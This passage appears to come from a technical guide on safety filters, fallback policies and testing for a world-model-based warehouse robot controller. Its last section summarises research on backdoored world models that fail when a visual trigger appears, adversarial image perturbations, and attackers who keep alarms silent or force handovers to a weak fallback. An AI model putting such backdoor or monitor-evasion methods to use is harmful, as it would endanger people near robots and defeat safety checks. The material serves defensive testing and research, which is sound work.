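| Observations delayed by ten steps (0.67 s) | The adaptive filter rescued many; the best alternative rescued half as many |

Each count comes from only 20 recordings. Replaying recorded actions also hides the stalling that UNISafe showed in simulation, because the task policy doesn't react to what the filter has done. The adaptive filter took about 40 ms per decision, more than twice as long as the others but within the 67 ms available.

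The theorem behind the method gives only a weak guarantee at these settings. In the simulated task, if new runs resemble the calibration runs, then with 95% probability the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most 30% of steps over a very long run, or at most 47% over 100 steps. For the hardware settings, the long-run limit is 45% and holds with 75% probability. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter has no formal safety guarantee and can react only after an error has appeared.

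The radius allows for a wrong state, but $V$ still assumes the old dynamics. On the wet floor, the robot's speed error is 0.1 m/s after a tenth of a second of braking. A filter that allows for 2.1 m/s instead of 2.0 m/s, but still assumes dry-floor braking, raises its estimate of the stopping distance from 1.6 m to 1.73 m, while the true distance is 2.6 m. The error also can't be detected until the robot brakes, whereas the simulated car's extra speed could be detected as soon as it entered the slippery zone. A warehouse robot therefore needs a separate estimate of its braking rate, either measured in short brake tests or fixed at a cautious value.

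### Checks on a model-free fallback

A learned fallback policy has to work in the states where it takes over from the planner. If it trains only on its own trajectories, those may never include being 1.8 m from a shelf at full speed, because a careful policy would have slowed down earlier. Bastani trains the recovery policy from states that the main controller reaches. The procedure runs the main controller for a random number of steps, then starts a recovery run from the resulting state unless that state is already unsafe.

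The fallback isn't needed in most states sampled this way, so a designer should also train it on many states where the trigger caused a switch. The designer should hold out other such states for testing. The fraction of held-out states from which the fallback fails is the failure probability $q$ in the threshold rule.

The fallback's errors should also differ from the planner's. Wang and colleagues warn that shared representations and data can make several parts of a system fail together. In the hypothetical wet-floor test, the planner failed from 98 of 200 starting states, the policy from 72, and both from 60. If their failures were independent, both would fail from only about 35 on average. The policy failed from 61% of the states where the planner failed, but from only 12% of the others. Its overall failure rate of 36% therefore greatly understates how often it would fail when the planner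 does.

To find what makes the planner and the fallback policy fail together, the designer can list what they share, including sensors, encoder, training data, imagined rollouts and critics, and then disturb each one in a test. For example, the designer can remove a box from the encoder's input while leaving it in the simulator. If both the planner and the policy drive into the box, the fallback needs another way to detect obstacles.

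Training a second network from a different random seed may not help much. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarises Sha's argument that reliability depends less on diversity than on a simple, reliable core that performs the critical functions. For the warehouse robot, this core could be a separate distance sensor that triggers the brakes without any learned component. A learned policy can still handle less urgent cases, as long as the emergency stop can always override it.

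The designer should measure the response time on the real machine, from when the danger becomes detectable to when the brakes take hold. The slowest responses matter more than the average. Every extra 0.1 s adds 0.2 m at full speed, so if the delay occasionally rises from 0.3 s to 0.6 s, the robot needs 2.2 m to stop instead of 1.6 m. The test should run with the planner, cameras and logging active, because they may compete for the same processor.

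The fallback needs a safe place to end. Bastani gives a hovering quadcopter as an example of a safe resting state, but hovering is safe only until the battery runs low, so a real quadcopter also needs a place to land. A warehouse robot can stop in an empty aisle, but elsewhere it may block an emergency exit or a forklift's path. Near exits and forklift routes, the recoverability check should require enough room to leave the area as well as to stop. A shield that returns control as soon as the state is recoverable also needs a holding time to prevent rapid switching.

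### Logging the executed action

Data from an intervention can improve the model only if the log pairs the outcome with the action that caused it. Suppose the planner proposes full speed near a shelf, the shield brakes instead, and the robot slows from 2.0 to 1.8 m/s. If the log contains only the proposed action, the world model learns that commanding full speed near a shelf slows the robot down. Its rollouts will then show the robot stopping by itself, so plans that drive at the shelf will look harmless. A cost critic trained on the same data will underestimate the cost of these plans, and both errors will get worse with more interventions.

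The log also needs accurate times. With a delay of 0.3 s, braking begins to affect the speed three decisions after the command. The model may learn to associate the braking with the wrong action unless its input includes recent commands.

The proposed action is still useful for training the task policy. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, Recovery RL trains this policy as if the proposed action had been executed, which makes the interventions part of the environment. They also note that the policy may keep proposing unsafe actions with high estimated value. This training lets the policy learn the results of its proposals while the shield is active, but a world model trained the same way would make false predictions about the machine.

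After an intervention, RECREG assigns the rejected action a value of zero and updates the executed action's value using the observed outcome. Using zero assumes that rewards are never negative. If a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches its goal, zero is better than any real return, and the policy would learn to prefer rejected actions. In that case, the designer has to assign rejected actions a value below the lowest possible return.

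The log should record the proposed action, the executed action, the controller that chose it, the trigger signal and when the command took effect. The calibration data should also include recovery actions. Cao and Bansal note that their theorem may not apply if the filter intervenes during operation but did not intervene during the calibration runs.

Each logged stop also tests the stopping calculation. If the robot expected to stop in 1.6 m but needed 1.9 m, the designer should increase the distance used by the recoverability check immediately, before retraining the world model.

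## Testing the combined controller

The world model, the trigger signal and the fallback can each pass their own tests and still fail to prevent collisions when combined. The trigger may detect most errors but too late for braking to help, or the fallback may be weakest in the states where it takes over. To find out whether switching helps, the designer has to compare the complete controller with simpler versions of it.

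### Four controllers on the same runs

The test needs at least four controllers. One always follows the planner, another always follows the model-free policy, and a third uses the switching rule. The fourth hands control to the policy as often and for as long as the rule does, but at random times rather than in response to the trigger signal. All four are tested with the same starting states and faults.

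Suppose the warehouse robot makes 1,000 simulated runs with each controller, and the switching rule uses the policy for 10% of the driving time. The results might look like this:

| Controller | Collisions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Planner only | 200 | 790 |
| Policy only | 120 | 640 |
| Random switching | 190 | 770 |
| Switching rule | 62 | 850 |

The switching rule has 138 fewer collisions than the planner alone. Random switching accounts for ten of these, because a more careful policy drives for a tenth of the time. The other 128 come from switching at the right moments, which is what DreamLedger's matched-refusal test measured for individual predictions. The policy-only runs show that the planner is worth keeping here. If the policy alone had collided only 50 times, adding the planner would have meant more completed tasks but also more collisions.

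Because the starting states match, the designer can also compare outcomes run by run. Suppose the controller collides under both random switching and the rule in 50 runs, only under random switching in 140, and only under the rule in 12. If the timing of switches made no difference, the 152 runs with different outcomes would split about evenly, so chance can't plausibly explain a split of 140 to 12. The designer should still examine the 12 runs in which the rule did worse.

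The random controller can copy its handover times from one of the rule's runs in a different layout. It shouldn't choose at random at every decision, because rapid switching is itself dangerous. A fifth controller that switches at a fixed combination of speed and distance would show whether the trigger signal adds anything to those two measurements.

A separate emergency brake should stay active throughout tests on the real machine. The designer should count each activation as a failure of the controller under test.

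In their October 2026 review, Wang and colleagues recommend reporting safety and usefulness separately. Besides collisions and completed tasks, the designer should report completion time, the number of interventions and the smallest distance to an obstacle.

### Injecting faults

Normal runs contain few serious model errors, so they hardly test the switching rule. The designer therefore has to create errors at known times.

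| Injected fault | Effect at 2 m/s | Where the error first enters |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier load or wet floor | Braking rate falls from 2 to 1 m/s², so the robot needs 2.6 m to stop instead of 1.6 m | Training data if they lack such conditions, otherwise the dynamics model |
| Camera images arrive 0.3 s late | The robot is 0.6 m ahead of the position in the image | Observations |
| No lidar readings for 0.5 s | The robot drives 1 m without new readings | Observations |
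| New box that the encoder omits | The model predicts a clear path | Latent state |
| Brakes respond 0.3 s later than usual | The robot needs 2.2 m to stop | Execution |

The last column applies a rule from Wang and colleagues, who divide the control loop into six stages: data and observations, state and memory, dynamics, planning, execution, and feedback. They attribute a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety goes wrong, and treat later errors as consequences. This helps the designer choose a remedy. Images that arrive late and a wrong braking prediction can each cause the same collision, but retraining the dynamics model would correct only the prediction.

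A collision alone doesn't show where the error began, so the log should include the observations with their times, the latent state and the predicted outcomes of the candidate plans, as well as the proposed and executed actions. Since the designer knows which fault caused each error, they can also test whether someone reading the log would identify the right cause.

Wang and colleagues also recommend testing faults in the protection itself, such as a delayed alarm, a disabled monitor or an unavailable backup controller. The tests should include each fault at several strengths and at different distances from an obstacle. They should also include some faults that the designer didn't use to set the alarm threshold.

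### Recording when each event happened

For every run, the designer records when the model became wrong, when the alarm came, when the fallback took effect and what happened. The review defines three delays that can be calculated from such a record:

- Detection latency runs from the start of the error or hazard, as established by an independent reference, to the first alarm that the controller can act on.
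- Intervention latency runs from the alarm until the fallback takes effect.
- Recovery time runs from when the system enters an unsafe or degraded state until it is back in a safe state and its intended operating mode.

Every prediction is slightly wrong, so the designer has to define when an error begins to matter. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plans count as safe or which action the planner selects. In a simulator, the designer can give a copy of the planner the true dynamics and note when its decisions first differ from the original's.

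The record should also include a deadline, the last moment when full braking would still prevent the collision. Suppose the robot is driving at 2 m/s and is 6 m from an obstacle at time zero. Once the brakes take effect, it needs 2 m to stop on a wet floor and 1 m on a dry one, so the deadlines are 2.0 s and 2.5 s. In the hypothetical runs below, all times are in seconds, and the fallback is the learned policy.

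| Fault | Model wrong | Alarm | Fallback takes effect | Deadline | Outcome | Outcome with planner alone | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Safe stop | Collision | Collision prevented |
| Wet floor | 0.5 | None | Never | 2.0 | Collision | Collision | Missed alarm |
| Wet floor | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | Collision | Collision | Late alarm |
| Box omitted by encoder | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 | Collision | Collision | Fallback failure |
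| None | Never | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 | Safe stop | No collision | Needless switch |

The late alarm comes 0.1 s before the deadline, but the fallback takes effect 0.3 s after the alarm. Even with full braking from then on, the robot would hit the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s. A test of the alarm alone might still count this alarm as a success. In the run with the omitted box, a separate distance sensor raises the alarm in time for full braking to work, but the policy shares the planner's encoder and drives into the box.

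The designer can check whether a switch was needless by restoring the state just before the switch in a simulator and letting the planner continue. A switch can be needless even when the alarm detects a real model error, for example when a heavier load changes the braking distance but the aisle ahead is empty.

The same classification explains the results of the 1,000 runs with the switching rule:

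| Would the planner alone have collided? | Result with the switching rule | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Missed alarm, collision | 20 |
| Yes | Late alarm, collision | 30 |
| Yes | Fallback failure, collision | 10 |
| Yes | Collision prevented | 140 |
| No | Needless switch, no collision | 58 |
| No | Needless switch, collision | 2 |
| No | No switch | 740 |

The alarm detects 90% of the dangerous errors, but the controller prevents only 70% of the collisions:

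$$\frac{180}{200}\times\frac{150}{180}\times\frac{140}{150}=0.70.$$

Halving the number of late alarms would prevent about 14 more collisions, while halving missed alarms would prevent only about eight, because some of the new alarms would also come too late. In this case, the designer should first try to make the fallback act sooner.

Wang and colleagues found little published evidence covering the whole sequence from detection through timely switching to prevented harm, though their review of 163 works doesn't claim to cover the whole field. They discuss Li and Bastani's work on recoverable states and Domberg and Schildbach's anomaly detector, and conclude that these results don't establish the full sequence. They describe the same gap in runtime monitoring generally, where studies report detection without connecting the alarm to intervention and recovery. Cao and Bansal's tomato experiment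 comes closer because their filter turned failed runs into successful ones, but only in replays of recorded actions.

### How many runs a safety claim needs

If a controller fails with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

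After 200 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one failure occurs, the designer needs about 4,700 runs in total, and if two occur, about 6,300. Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high, since a warehouse with 100 runs a day would have a collision about every ten days.

Good controllers often fail such a test. One with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. Designers may then be tempted to make a small change and start again. If ten versions each have a true rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Designers should set the number of runs and the pass limit in advance, and report every version tested.

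The calculation also requires independent runs. Ten runs in each of 300 layouts make 3,000 runs, but if the layout largely determines the outcome, they provide little more evidence than 300 independent runs. The upper limit would then be closer to 1%.

The tested conditions must also match the conditions in use, or the designer has to correct for the difference. Suppose the robot fails in 3% of simulated wet-floor runs and in none of 3,000 dry ones, and 2% of its real runs are on a wet floor. Treating the 3% as exact, the overall failure rate could be as high as

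$$0.02\times3\%+0.98\times0.1\%\approx0.16\%.$$

Pooling the test runs would give a misleading rate if the designer had deliberately tested many more wet floors than the robot will encounter.

A test result applies only to the version the designer tested. According to the review, a model update can affect the latent state, the ranking of plans, the alarm threshold and the fallback's compatibility all at once. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new versions on a fixed set of cases and on newly discovered hazards.

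### Why averages can hide severe failures

Suppose a fast controller earns a return of 10 in 999 runs and 0 in one run that ends in a serious crash. Its average return is 9.99, which is higher than that of a slower controller that earns 9.5 in every run and never crashes.

Average safety cost can also be misleading. If every collision has a cost of 1, a controller that brushes against shelves at 0.1 m/s in 20 of 1,000 runs has an average cost of 0.02. A controller that hits a person at full speed in two of 1,000 runs has an average cost of 0.002, so it looks ten times safer. Giving severe collisions a higher cost helps, but a rare one may still have little effect on the average. With a cost of 100 for hitting a person, one such collision in 10,000 runs adds only 0.01.

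Rare, severe failures are easier to see in an average over the worst 1% of runs than in an average over all runs. If one of 1,000 runs has a penalty of 100 and the rest have none, the average over all runs is 0.1, but the average over the worst ten is 10. Neither average accounts for failures that didn't happen during the test, so the designer should report the number of collisions at each level of severity, along with the number of runs and the hours or distance driven. Impact speeds are also useful, as are near misses, because a robot that often passes within 2 cm of a shelf may have avoided hitting it only by luck.

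### Deliberate manipulation

The tests so far assume that errors arise by accident, but someone might also tamper with the world model or its observations. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) studied tampering with the model in simulation. They built compromised pretrained world models that behave almost normally until a certain visual pattern appears, and used these models for planning or for training policies. They reported success rates for planning and average returns for the policies.

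| Controller and task | Without the pattern | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, reaching with an arm | 78% | 11% |
| Planner, pushing a block | 82% | 1% |
| Planner, moving a cube | 67% | 25% |
| Policy trained in the model, walking | 961 | 42 |
| Policy trained in the model, running like a cheetah | 861 | 1 |

A walking policy trained in a clean model earned 940 with or without the pattern, so the pattern alone did not cause the failures. Ordinary checks often missed the problem, since three of four compromised models had prediction errors on clean data within the normal range for clean models. Moderate retraining on clean data left the triggered failures in place, while retraining strong enough to remove them also made normal control much worse.

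These results suggest that a policy trained inside the planner's world model may be a poor fallback if that model is compromised. This is an inference, because Riaño and colleagues tested planners and policies separately, with different world models, and did not test a controller that switches between them.

A detector doesn't solve the problem on its own. One detector separated normal from manipulated images perfectly at first, but did no better than chance against a modified version of the attack. Riaño and colleagues add that even with a reliable detector, the controller still needs a safe action at every step.

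Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, instead made small changes to the images that an unmodified model receives. On three simulated tasks, they used a world model to score two action sequences, one suited to the actual state and one to a different state. With altered images, the model scored the unsuitable sequence higher in 63% to 90% of cases. Training the encoder to resist such changes reduced this to between 7% and 15%. Altered images also reduced planning success, and the more robust encoder restored most of it for the two planning models they tested. Training only the part that predicts the next latent state helped little, because that part can't distinguish two situations once the encoder has given them the same latent state.

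The attacker in this study had full access to the model's parameters, so the results describe a worst case. Experiments on whether altered images could corrupt policy training were inconclusive.

An attacker has a reason to keep the alarm from triggering, since the fallback then never takes over. Wang and colleagues describe a related result for conventional state estimators, in which manipulated measurements increased the estimation error while keeping the residual low. They caution that such results may not carry over unchanged to learned latent models.

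An attacker might also want to trigger the alarm to force the controller onto a weak fallback. This is an inference, since none of these studies tests it. Such an attack could work if, for example, the policy is unsafe on a wet floor or an emergency stop leaves the robot in a forklift's path.

The designer can test the consequences of a manipulated alarm in a simulator, without building an attack, by switching the alarm off during each injected fault and on during normal driving at the moments when a handover would be most dangerous. If a forced handover to the policy causes collisions but forced braking from the same states does not, the alarm should trigger the brakes in those states. Wang and colleagues advise keeping results for attacks separate from results for natural faults, because an attack's success rate doesn't measure how often harm occurs naturally. Surviving random faults also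 isn't evidence that a controller can withstand an attacker who adapts to its defences.
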